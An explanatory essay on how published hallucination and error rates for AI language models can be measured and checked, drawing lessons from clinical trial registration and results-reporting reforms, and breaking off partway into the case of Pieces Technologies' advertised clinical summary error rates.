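# Making published hallucination and error rates for AI models credible

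## What a published hallucination rate measures

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. The term is used mainly for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn to write by predicting the next word across enormous amounts of text. Their writing is fluent whether or not it is accurate, so a reader cannot identify the false sentences by their tone. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading model of the day for the first author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because the birthday is in autumn.

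A hallucination rate is the number of hallucinations divided by a stated total. Developers publish such rates in launch announcements and in system cards, the documents that report their tests of a model at release. Companies that build products on the models put the rates in advertisements. Hospitals and law firms may choose a product partly based on these rates, but few can repeat the measurement.

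A hallucination rate of "2%" has no definite meaning on its own. It depends on what the testers counted as an error, what they divided by, which questions they asked and who graded the answers. It also depends on the test conditions they set, meaning everything besides the model that can change the score: the instructions, tools, web access, settings and number of tries. Changing any of these choices can change the rate even when the model stays the same.

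### What counts as an error

The term "hallucination" has changed meaning as it moved between research fields. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace it to work on machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source text. Researchers on summarisation then applied it to any passage in a summary that the source document does not support, even if the passage is true. Once people began asking models questions without supplying a document, the term came to include false statements about the world.

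The same sentence can count as a hallucination under one of these meanings but not another. Suppose a model reads a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, it replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A summarisation researcher may mark that as a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who studies general question answering may not, because it is true. Liu and colleagues therefore want test designers to specify the standard for what is true, which may be a document, a database or the real world, and to state which source takes precedence when two conflict. An output contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false by that standard. Claims that the standard cannot settle are recorded as unknown.

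Published definitions of hallucination vary widely. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for confident, plausible falsehoods. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) includes "any instance in which a model generates misleading medical content", and its categories cover flawed reasoning as well as false facts. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) applies the word to any answer a model gives when it should have declined. One of its tests has 100 questions with no supporting evidence supplied, so every answer counts as a hallucination, even a true one.

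A program that drafts hospital notes might write "no known allergies" when nobody asked the patient. If the patient happens to have none, the statement is true but unsupported. A test that looks only for false statements misses this error, so a hospital needs one that checks the note against the record of the consultation. Otherwise, the program could make the same unsupported claim about a patient who is allergic to penicillin.

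Hedged answers cause a similar problem. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced a widely used set of short factual questions, instructs graders to mark a wrong answer as incorrect even if the model hedges it. Liu and colleagues would treat "X is true" and "X is likely true" as different claims. Both rules are defensible, but they will give different rates for a model that hedges often.

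### What to divide by

On a hypothetical test of 100 questions, Model A answers 60 correctly and 10 wrongly. It abstains on the other 30, meaning it declines to answer or says it does not know. Model B also gets 10 wrong, but answers 85 correctly and abstains on only 5.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 85 |
| Wrong | 10 | 10 |
| Abstained | 30 | 5 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 10% | 10% |
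| Wrong, as a share of attempted answers | 14% | 11% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 25% | 67% |

The models tie by the first total, B is slightly better by the second, and B looks far worse by the third, though all the arithmetic is right. The 14% is the chance that an answer from A is wrong, given that A answers. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) reports the complement of this figure, the share of attempted questions answered correctly. The 25% is how often A gives a false answer instead of declining to answer when it lacks the right one. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses "hallucination rate" for this last quantity, but its total also includes partly correct answers, which the invented test leaves out.

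A reader who sees "25%" in a headline will probably assume that a quarter of the answers are false, which is nearly double the real share for Model A.

A hallucination rate depends heavily on how often the model abstains. A model that declined every question would be useless, but its hallucination rate as a share of all questions would be zero. A published rate therefore needs to include the shares of correct answers and abstentions. Accuracy alone is also an inadequate guide. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares an older model that answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% incorrectly with a newer one that answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on about half.

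How often a model abstains depends on how the test is scored. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − (1 − p)L, which is positive only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). With no penalty, any guess that has a chance of being right has a positive expected score. With a penalty of 1 point the threshold is 50%, and with a penalty of 3 it is 75%. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues stated such rules in the questions and found that models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. Jackson and colleagues tell every model that abstaining is better than a wrong answer. Rates measured with that instruction are not comparable with rates measured without it.

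Software around the model can matter even more. In the same experiments, Kalai and colleagues had each model answer twice, compare its two answers, and abstain if they disagreed. By the scores they report, this cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% of questions to about 14%, and its correct answers from 49% to 42%, without any change to the underlying model.

### Claims and responses

A chatbot's response to an ordinary request may contain ten or twenty factual claims. Suppose a model writes 100 responses of ten claims each, and 20 of the 1,000 claims are false, spread over 15 responses. The hallucination rate is then 2% if counted per claim and 15% if counted per response.

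If each claim has the same chance q of being false, independently of the others, a response with k claims contains at least one falsehood with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k. When q is 1%, 9.6% of ten-claim responses and 39% of fifty-claim responses contain at least one falsehood. Long answers can therefore have a high error rate per response even when the rate per claim is low. A lawyer who must withdraw a brief over one invented case cares about the rate per response.

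OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* notes that claim-level error rates are far lower than response-level rates because most responses contain many claims. Its headline figure is a 30% relative drop in the share of responses with errors, compared with the previous model. On its own, that could mean a fall from 10% to 7% or from 1% to 0.7%.

A published rate also depends on how severe an error must be to count. In a 2025 chart for its gpt-5-thinking model, OpenAI reported that 4.5% of claims were incorrect and 4.8% of responses contained a major incorrect claim, with 7.2 correct claims per response. If errors were independent, about 29% of responses of that length would contain at least one. Part of the gap must exist because the 4.8% figure counts only major errors, and part may exist because errors are concentrated in a few responses. The two percentages are not enough to determine how much each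 factor contributes.

### How many outputs

A test looks at a sample of outputs, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different count. The usual way to express this is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in 95 out of 100 repeated samples. For an observed rate p in n independent outputs, the textbook approximation is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

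Ten errors in 100 questions give an error rate of 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to 16%. A hundred errors in 1,000 questions give the same rate, but the interval narrows to between 8% and 12%. Model A's rate of 25% is based on only 40 questions, so its interval runs from about 12% to 38%. On a test this small, rates of 7% for one model and 10% for another would not show that the first is better.

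The approximation works badly when errors are rare. A common correction is to add a few imaginary errors and non-errors to the count before applying the formula. For ten errors in 100, this changes the interval to roughly 5% to 18%.

Either version accounts only for random variation in which questions were sampled. If the questions are unlike those that users ask, or if the grader is biased, a larger sample makes the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

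### What the grader gets wrong

Human grading is slow and expensive, so developers and researchers widely use a second language model as the grader. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out what the grader's own mistakes do to a score. A grader can flag a correct output or pass a false one. Let f be the share of correct outputs that it wrongly flags, s the share of false outputs that it catches, and e the true error rate. Rewritten for errors instead of correct answers, their result is that on average

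reported rate = s × e + f × (1 − e).

When false outputs are rare, even a good grader can greatly inflate the reported hallucination rate. If 10 of 10,000 outputs are false, the true rate is 0.1%. A grader that catches every false output but wrongly flags 1% of correct ones would flag those 10 and about 100 of the 9,990 correct ones. The reported rate would be 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. If the developer then made the model ten times as reliable, the reported rate would fall only to 1.01%, a change too small to notice. The same grader distorts high rates much less. With 2,000 false outputs in 10,000, it would report 20.8% instead of 20%.

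Errors that the grader misses lower the published rate. If a grader raises no false alarms but catches only half of the false outputs, a true rate of 2% is reported as 1%. The extreme case in Lee and colleagues' paper is a grader that passes everything, which gives any model a perfect score. So a very low published rate may reflect a very good model or a lenient grader, and readers can't tell which from the rate alone.

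If f and s are known, the formula can be rearranged to give the true rate, which is (reported rate − f) ÷ (s − f). Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. Applying it requires people to label a sample of outputs for comparison with the grader's verdicts. Lee and colleagues calculate that about 200 labelled examples can be enough to narrow a middling score to a range of ten percentage points, but that range is far too wide for a very low rate. For example, if the grader wrongly flags 5 of 500 outputs that people have judged correct, its real false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 2.3%. A reported rate of 1.1% would then be consistent with a true rate of zero or of 0.7%.

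Having people recheck only the flagged outputs takes less work. In the example, they would read 110 outputs instead of 10,000. This removes the false alarms but doesn't catch errors that the grader passed. Finding those requires checking a random sample of the outputs marked correct.

According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), researchers routinely report raw grader scores without a correction or a confidence interval. Also according to the paper, correcting two models' scores with one shared set of human labels can introduce a large bias into the comparison if the grader is weak and behaves differently on the two models.

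Careful graders also disagree about some answers. The instructions in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* accept 115k and 124k as answers to one numerical question and reject 113k. Jackson and colleagues class "25" as partly correct when the reference answer is 24.8. *SimpleQA Verified* lists both approximate numbers and correct answers with extra information among the cases on which graders disagree. Such cases barely affect the total when a model makes many errors, but they may make up most of the count when it makes very few.

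### When a test finds no errors

When the error count is zero, the textbook confidence interval fails because it gives 0% plus or minus 0. The rule of three, used in medicine, is a simple substitute. If n independent outputs contain no errors, and n is more than about 30, we can say with 95% confidence that the true error rate is below about 3/n. This is because the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − p)^n, where p is the true error rate, and setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives very nearly 3/n.

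*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applies the rule of three to surgeons' reports of zero deaths or complications in keyhole operations. No deaths in 100 operations is consistent with a death rate of up to 3%. Similarly, 300 outputs without a hallucination support a hallucination rate below 1%, and 3,000 support one below 0.1%. A claim of fewer than one error in 100,000, such as Pieces Technologies made for its clinical software, would need about 300,000 outputs without an error.

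The same arithmetic gives the rarest error that a sample of a given size is likely to reveal. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) note in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that an event with a true rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 conversations. A sample of that size could easily miss anything much rarer.

The rule requires independent outputs, and 300 questions asked ten times each are not 3,000 independent trials. It also requires a search good enough to find any error that exists. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who pool medical studies, advises readers of any "no serious adverse effects" statement to ask how thorough the detection was, how many patients the researchers followed, and for how long. If a grader catches only half of a language model's errors, the limit doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

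The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for drug trials. A vendor with no errors in 3,000 medical notes can claim an overall error rate below 0.1%. If 100 of those notes concern children, the data support only a rate below 3% for children.

### Test rates and field error rates

A test rate measures how often a model makes errors on chosen questions under chosen conditions, unlike a field error rate, which covers ordinary use. In ordinary use, people ask what they like, attach messy documents and change their minds partway through.

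A model's published error rate can differ from the rate users encounter simply because the test has a different mix of questions. Kalai and colleagues show mathematically that a model fresh from its first stage of training should get arbitrary facts wrong at a rate at least about equal to the share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. It will rarely miss a country's capital, which the text repeats many times. If a finished model errs on 30% of questions about obscure birthdays and 1% of questions about capitals, a test split evenly between them gives an error rate of 15.5%, while users who ask about nineteen capitals for every birthday encounter a rate of about 2.5%.

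Test designers often choose hard questions because easy ones no longer separate good models from better ones. In the system card for GPT-5.2, OpenAI describes safety tests built around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. A vendor who tests a product on short, clean documents gets an error rate lower than it would be in average traffic, and has less reason to disclose this.

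Some tests fall between a quiz and everyday use. For its GPT-5.2 hallucination figures, OpenAI used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and a grading model with web access, and it reported both errors per claim and major errors per response. This is much closer to everyday use than a quiz is. But for the comparison in its launch announcement, OpenAI ran the model at maximum reasoning effort with a search tool on, and many everyday users will have neither.

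Developers can sample their own traffic, but outsiders generally cannot because the conversations are private. Sheahan and Carroll, writing for OpenAI, tested a public substitute, a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to release them. They had five OpenAI models write new replies in about 100,000 of those chats, used a model to grade the replies for 19 kinds of bad behaviour, and compared the results with rates in private traffic. For three of the models, the public estimates were off by a factor of about three on average. Estimates that accurate can help separate common failures from rare ones, but they could not confirm that a rate is 1% rather than 3%. The method did much worse on a group of six behaviours tied to tool use and longer tasks, which includes "fabricated facts", the category closest to hallucination.

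### What an outsider would need

To check a test rate, an outsider needs enough to repeat the count and, ideally, the test:

- the written definition of an error, with the grading instructions and the rules for partial, hedged and unverifiable answers;
- the raw counts of correct, wrong and abstained answers, and of claims per response where the rate is per claim;
- the questions, how the tester chose them, and any that the tester dropped;
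- the exact model version, prompts, tools and settings, and the number of tries per question;
- the outputs themselves with the grader's verdicts, plus a sample that people have labelled independently.

If a developer publishes all its test questions, they may end up in the next model's training data, and the test would then measure memory. The developer can avoid this by showing the full set to an outside checker under confidentiality, or by letting the checker write new questions using the same method.

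A field error rate is harder to check, because the evidence consists of other people's conversations, medical notes or legal files. An outsider needs a random sample of real outputs and must draw it or watch it being drawn, because a vendor could select outputs that produce the rate it wants. Each output must come with the material that would reveal an error, such as the patient's record for a clinical summary. The outsider also needs to know how many outputs the product generated over the period, which model versions produced them, and whether staff corrected any before the count. User complaints cannot replace such a sample, because people report only the errors they notice.

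## How drug trials came to be registered, and what that changed

An outsider with the questions, outputs and grading records behind a published hallucination rate can check that rate, but cannot tell from this material whether the developer ran a second test and never mentioned it. Similarly, a drug company could once run five trials of a drug, publish the most favorable one and let doctors assume there were no others.

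Selective reporting means publishing the favourable results and leaving out the others. Outcome switching has a similar effect within a single trial, when researchers plan to judge a drug by one measure, find that it fails, and report another on which it did well. Since 2004 prosecutors, journal editors and legislators have tried to stop both practices, mainly by making researchers enter their plans in a public register before they know the results. Because the registers are public, other researchers have been able to measure how well the rules work.

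### The paroxetine lawsuit

Paroxetine is an antidepressant that GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) sold as Paxil in the United States and Seroxat in Britain. The US had not approved it for children, but American doctors can prescribe an approved drug for other uses. According to Pink Sheet's 2004 trade report *GSK Settles On Paxil Data Disclosure*, sales of Paxil for children and adolescents with mood disorders were $55 million in 2002.

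On 2 June 2004 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GSK for fraud. According to CBS News' *Glaxo Settles Paxil Lawsuit*, Spitzer said the company had conducted at least five studies of Paxil in young people and released only one, which had mixed results. He alleged that the others failed to show that the drug worked and indicated that it might increase suicidal thoughts and acts in some patients. An internal document from 1999 referred to managing the release of data "to minimize any potential negative commercial impact".

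GSK called the fraud charge unfounded. Its spokeswoman said the company had already disclosed the data in posters, in letters to doctors and at professional meetings, and was settling to avoid the cost of litigation. Even if that is right, a doctor who searched the medical journals for evidence on paroxetine in children would have found only one of the five studies.

Under the settlement of August 2004, GSK had to post summaries of its trials in an online register. By the end of 2005, the register had to cover every study completed since 27 December 2000 and any older studies likely to matter to a doctor's judgement. For drugs already on the market, new results were due within ten months of a trial's completion. GSK also had to buy advertisements of at least half a page for the register in seven leading journals. Kondro (2004, *New standard of disclosure set*) adds that the summaries had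 to mention trials that ended early and mid-trial changes of method, and that the obligation lasted ten years.

The money was a minor part of the deal. GSK paid $2.5 million, less than a twentieth of one year's paediatric Paxil sales, although Spitzer had sought a sum that reflected the profits. The register was a real advance, and *GlaxoSmithKline to set up comprehensive online clinical trials register* (Dyer, 2004) called it the first comprehensive one in the industry. But GSK ran it on its own website and other companies were not bound by it, so a doctor choosing between paroxetine and a competitor's drug might still have a full record for paroxetine and a selective one for the other drug.

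### Seventy-four antidepressant studies

The lawsuit concerned one drug. To find out how far selective reporting had distorted the evidence on antidepressants as a class, researchers needed a complete list of the trials, including unpublished ones. The US drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had such a list. A company seeking approval for a drug must register with the FDA every trial it intends to rely on and specify the methods in advance. It later submits the raw data and the results obtained with those methods, and FDA statisticians run their own analyses.

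For *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues obtained the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants it approved between 1987 and 2004. The reviews covered 74 studies with 12,564 patients. For each study, the team noted whether the FDA considered the result positive on the primary outcome, the main measure researchers choose in advance to judge the treatment. They then searched for a matching journal article and, if they found none, wrote to the manufacturer.

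| FDA's verdict | Studies | Published in line with the verdict | Published as positive despite the verdict | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| All | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

Someone reading only the journals would have found 51 studies, of which 48 (94%) appeared positive. The FDA judged 38 of 74 studies (51%) to be positive.

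The 11 articles in the fourth column are cases of outcome switching. In each, the drug had failed to beat placebo by a statistically significant margin on the outcome the researchers had specified in advance, and the article presented a different, positive result as if it were the main one. Two mentioned the failed outcome less prominently, and the other nine left it out.

Turner and colleagues also calculated how much the journals exaggerated the drugs' benefit. They used a standard effect size, which is the difference between the average scores of patients on the drug and patients on placebo, divided by the spread of scores among patients. The effect size was 0.31 in the FDA's data for all 74 studies and 0.41 in the journal articles, about a third higher. The journals' figure was higher for each of the 12 drugs.

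Both practices contributed to that gap. By the FDA's figures, published studies had an average effect of 0.37, and unpublished ones 0.15. Leaving out the unpublished studies raises the overall average from 0.31 to 0.37, and the way the journals presented the rest raises it to 0.41. A rule that made companies publish every trial but let them choose what to emphasise would have closed only a little over half of the gap.

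Antidepressants still did better than placebo in the complete data. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had held back the disappointing studies or journal editors had turned them down. The effect on a doctor deciding whether to prescribe the drugs is the same in either case.

### Registration as a condition of publication

In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members edit many of the most prestigious medical journals, announced that those journals would stop publishing unregistered trials. According to *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?*, from 2005 researchers who wanted to publish a trial in a member journal had to register it before enrolling the first participant.

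The rule works because a company must register its trials at the start, when it can't know which will succeed. It therefore has to register every trial it might later want to publish, including those that will fail. Anyone can then use the public list to look for missing results, as Turner and colleagues did with the FDA's files. Each entry also names the trial's primary outcome and its secondary outcomes, which are less important measures, so readers can check whether the published article changed them. Depositing a time-stamped plan before the results are known is called preregistration, and researchers have since proposed it for AI evaluations too.

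But the rule does not require anyone to report results. A company that registers a trial, dislikes the outcome and never writes an article has fully complied. The only penalty for breaking the rule is a rejected manuscript, and the author can then submit it to a journal outside the group.

Compliance has also been patchy. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*, a study from December 2025, traced 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017, about a decade after the rule began, and found that researchers had registered 64% of them in advance. For the rest, nobody can rule out that the researchers chose the outcomes after the data started to come in.

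### The US law on results

Congress had already passed a law in 1997 creating a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, for trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 expanded the registration requirement and added a requirement to report results. The party responsible for a trial, usually its sponsor, must submit summary results within one year of the primary completion date, when researchers collect the last measurement of the main outcome.

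A results entry is a set of tables, one for each outcome in the plan. It needs no journal's approval, and it has no discussion section where a sponsor could overemphasize a secondary finding. The law fills the main gap in the journals' rule by requiring sponsors to report failed trials whether or not they want to publish an article. At first, this requirement applied only if the FDA had already approved the product for some use. Regulations that took effect in January 2017 extended it, and it now applies whether or not the product is ever approved, according to Foley's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026), a law firm's guide for sponsors.

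By July 2024 ClinicalTrials.gov held more than 500,000 studies. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* explains that most of them are not legally required to report. The exemptions include phase 1 trials, which are small early studies that mainly look at safety and dosage, as well as trials of behavioural treatments and studies that only observe patients. Trials run abroad often fall outside the law too. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found 1,468 overdue trials with no results on the register in October 2020, but counted only four as breaches of the US law. That count may be too low, because the tracking data did not yet reflect a federal court ruling from February 2020 that the law also covered trials from 2007 to 2017.

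### The CONSORT checklist

Registration produces a plan, but readers must also be able to compare it with the published article. Many older articles made that impossible because they never stated which outcome was the main one. In 1996, a group of researchers and editors issued CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), a checklist of what a trial report should contain, and it was expanded in 2001. It comes with a flow diagram that accounts for every participant from enrolment through treatment to the final analysis, so that reports do not omit patients who dropped out.

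The CONSORT checklist allows researchers to change a trial's outcome only if they report the change and give the reason. There can be good reasons, such as recruiting too slowly to count deaths or a better blood test becoming available halfway through.

The 2025 revision has 30 items and a new section on open science. Authors must now say where to find the trial's protocol (its full plan) and statistical analysis plan, and whether and how others can obtain the data. These additions matter because a registry entry is short. It may list "depression score at eight weeks" as the outcome but omit how the researchers will account for patients who leave in week three, and that choice alone can turn a negative result into a positive one.

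CONSORT has no enforcement arm of its own. It works only as far as journals insist on it.

### Did positive results become rarer?

If researchers had been choosing their outcomes after seeing the data, requiring them to name the outcomes in advance should reduce the number of successful trials. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked for this drop in large trials funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency. They included the 55 trials they found that tested drugs or dietary supplements against heart disease and cost more than $500,000 a year.

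Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

Simple arithmetic makes the mechanism plausible. Under the usual statistical threshold, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing significantly better than placebo on any one outcome. If researchers measure k independent outcomes and can choose among them afterwards, the chance of at least one such false positive is 1 − 0.975^k, which is 22% for ten outcomes and 40% for twenty. Outcomes in a real trial tend to be correlated, so the true chance is lower, but it still grows with each extra measure.

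Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to present those benefits as the main result, nearly half of the trials could have looked successful, not far from the share before 2000.

Kaplan and Irvin considered other explanations for the fall in positive results. The share of trials using placebo barely changed (60% before, 64% after), so a shift to harder comparisons with effective treatments is an unlikely cause. Companies had contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, but commercial influence would be expected to make results more favourable. Journals' preference for positive findings is also an unlikely cause, since nearly all trials of this size get published.

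Other explanations are harder to dismiss. Ordinary heart care improved over the period, so a new treatment had less to add. The institute was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, while outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones.

The type of outcome changed as well. Going by Kaplan and Irvin's trial tables, about 16 of the 30 earlier trials used an intermediate measure such as blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. A drug can lower blood pressure without preventing deaths, so the earlier trials' outcomes were easier to achieve. But this explains only part of the fall in the success rate. Among trials that counted events such as deaths, strokes and heart attacks, about 7 of 14 succeeded before 2000 and 1 of 21 afterwards.

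No analysis of these 55 trials can fully separate the effect of registration from everything else that changed around 2000, because all the early trials were unregistered and all the later ones were registered. Kaplan and Irvin say that their study cannot establish a cause. In a later review, *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, 33 of 120 very large trials (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. Compared with that, the earlier 57% looks high for large trials and the later 8% looks low. Registration probably explains some of the drop, but how much is unknown.

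### COMPare and the silent changes

Registration can expose outcome switching only if somebody compares the registered plan with the article. A team at Oxford investigated whether peer reviewers and editors were doing this before publication.

For their project COMPare, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials published between October 2015 and January 2016 in five leading medical journals that endorsed the CONSORT reporting guidelines. They compared the outcomes in each article with those in the protocol or registry entry from before the trial. Whenever the two differed without an explanation, they sent the journal a correction letter to publish. They posted their assessments and correspondence online.

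Of the 67 trials, 58 needed a correction letter. *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* reports that, across the project, the articles left out 354 outcomes that the researchers had specified in advance and added 357 new ones without saying so. That is an average of more than five of each per trial, in journals that had required registration for a decade.

These totals combine primary and secondary outcomes, so an omitted question about sleep quality counts as much as a switched main result. Many of the omissions may be harmless cuts made to save space, but readers of the article can't tell which ones are, because the authors did not disclose the changes.

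The journals published 23 of the 58 letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* printed letters but publicly objected that COMPare had used early registry entries as the standard, even though these are often vague or out of date, and had ignored legitimate later amendments. The objection is partly fair, because an amendment made before anyone has seen the results is not suspicious, and an outsider working from the first entry may misjudge it. But under the CONSORT guidelines, authors should declare changes in the article so that readers do not have to reconstruct a trial's history. And if registry entries are too vague to check an article against, they do little to prevent outcome switching.

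In a second 2019 paper, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues analysed how the trials' authors had replied. Some thought it acceptable to specify outcomes after a trial had begun. Others saw no reason to mention a change in the article, or argued that readers should trust them. Much outcome switching may therefore come from researchers who don't know the rules they agreed to follow. A stricter registry would not fix that. Editors could catch most cases, whatever the motive, by comparing each manuscript with its registry entry before accepting it.

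### Late results and absent fines

Sponsors often fail to report trial results on time, even though this duty, unlike a journal's checklist, carries legal penalties. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, examined 4,209 trials whose results were due under the 2017 regulations. Sponsors had reported results on time for 1,722 trials (41%), late for 964, and not at all for 1,523. Compliance had not improved since July 2018.

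Companies have reported their trResults on time more often than other sponsors, although the paroxetine case might suggest the opposite. According to Fierce Biotech's *More than half clinical trials still hidden from public view*, companies had reported 50% of their trials on time, against 34% for universities and other non-commercial sponsors and 31% for the US government. Sponsors with many trials did far better than those with few. Large drug companies have departments for regulatory paperwork, which a hospital doctor running one trial lacks, so much of the missing evidence may be the result of neglect. The compliance figures cannot show how many of the missing results were unfavourable.

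DeVito and colleagues blamed poor compliance on a lack of enforcement. Goldacre said at the time that, as far as the team knew, the FDA had never imposed a fine. The law allows fines of up to $10,000 a day, according to *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*, a 2026 report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. A year of fines at that rate would total $3.65 million, more than GSK paid to settle with New York.

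The FDA can fine a sponsor only after a slow procedure. It first sends a "pre-notice" inviting the sponsor to correct the problem. If the sponsor doesn't, the agency reviews the case and may issue a formal notice of noncompliance, after which the sponsor has 30 days to act before it risks a penalty. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* counted 232 pre-notices between 2013 and April 2026, and eight formal notices since 2021. In July 2026, the penalties column on the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page was empty for all eight.

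The FDA has preferred publicity to fines. A campaign group, Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, petitioned it to publish its pre-notices and start penalising offenders. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, the agency agreed to the first request but refused the second, citing its discretion. The Oxford group had already built a public tracker, the Bennett Institute's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, which names sponsors with overdue trials and estimates the fines the government could have collected. The institute was still updating it in November 2026.

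Enforcement became somewhat more active in 2026. On 30 March the FDA wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that appeared to lack the required results. Its announcement, FDA (2026), reports that 29.6% of studies very likely to fall under the law had no results. The comparable share in DeVito and colleagues' data was 36%. The lower figure may reflect a real improvement, but the two groups selected their trials differently, and the FDA's figure doesn't account for results that were reported late. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results", although companies were the most compliant group in the 2020 data.

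The messages asked for voluntary compliance. In October the agency went further and sent noncompliance letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex. Russo (2026) reported the letters the following month in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*.

Europe has a similar problem. *Key Finding* (Pkhakadze, 2026) reports that sponsors there post only 48% of results within the legal time limit, and that the European Medicines Agency plans new enforcement measures.

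Results tend to come out eventually. Researchers had reported results for 58% of the California trials within two years of completion and 81% within five, counting the register, articles, abstracts and posters. A five-year delay is a serious problem for a doctor deciding on a treatment now. It would be worse for AI models, which developers replace every few months.

### Which flaws remain

Each reform deals with a different way of misleading readers, and each depends on someone to enforce it.

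| Reform | What it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| GSK settlement, 2004 | Unpublished results at one company | Every other company |
| Journals' registration rule, 2005 | Trials that nobody outside knows about, and plans that nobody can check | Registered trials whose results never appear |
| US law of 2007 | Missing results | Exempt trials, and sponsors who expect no fine |
| CONSORT, latest revision 2025 | Articles that hide the main outcome, dropouts or changes of plan | Journals that endorse the checklist without applying it |

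A trial can comply with all of these rules and still mislead. Suppose a company tests its new painkiller against half the usual dose of a competitor's drug. It registers the plan, follows it exactly, posts the results on time and reports every outcome. The new drug wins, but the result is little help in deciding which one a patient should take. Registration lets an expert who reads the entry see that the comparison was weak, but it doesn't stop the company from advertising the win. An AI developer could likewise register a hallucination test made up of easy questions and advertise the low error rate.

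The rules also leave the sponsor's figures largely unverified. Staff at the National Library of Medicine, which runs ClinicalTrials.gov, review entries for completeness and obvious errors, but they do not have the patients' records. When a company applies for approval, the FDA's statisticians receive the raw data and can recalculate the result, which is why Turner and colleagues could judge the journals against the agency's verdicts. A trial that never forms part of an application may not get this check.

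## Pieces Technologies and the claim of fewer than one severe hallucination in 100,000

Hospitals were already using AI software from Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, when the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, looked into the software's advertised error rates. At least four large Texas hospitals were sending the company patient data in real time. With a new drug, by contrast, the FDA can recalculate the results before approval. In a September 2024 press release, Paxton called the company's error rates "likely inaccurate". Pieces maintained that its figures were right, and neither side published the data that would settle the matter.

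### The product and its advertised rates

According to D Magazine, Pieces's software went through as many as 6,000 pages of doctors' notes, monitor readings and lab results in a hospital patient's record and produced a 150-word summary, which it updated every two minutes. Staff used the summaries on ward rounds and when handing patients over to colleagues. If a summary wrongly stated that a patient had stopped taking a blood thinner, the nurse coming on shift might have no reason to check the full record.

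In August 2023 Pieces Technologies (2023) announced that its software had written a million summaries in seven months, with a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.1%. The company guaranteed its low hallucination rate by contract, and its chief executive said it was on track for less than one severe error in a million summaries. D Magazine left out the word "severe" when it reported that, according to Pieces, 0.1% of the summaries had errors. This made the claim much stronger, because a summary with only minor errors does not count towards a severe hallucination rate.

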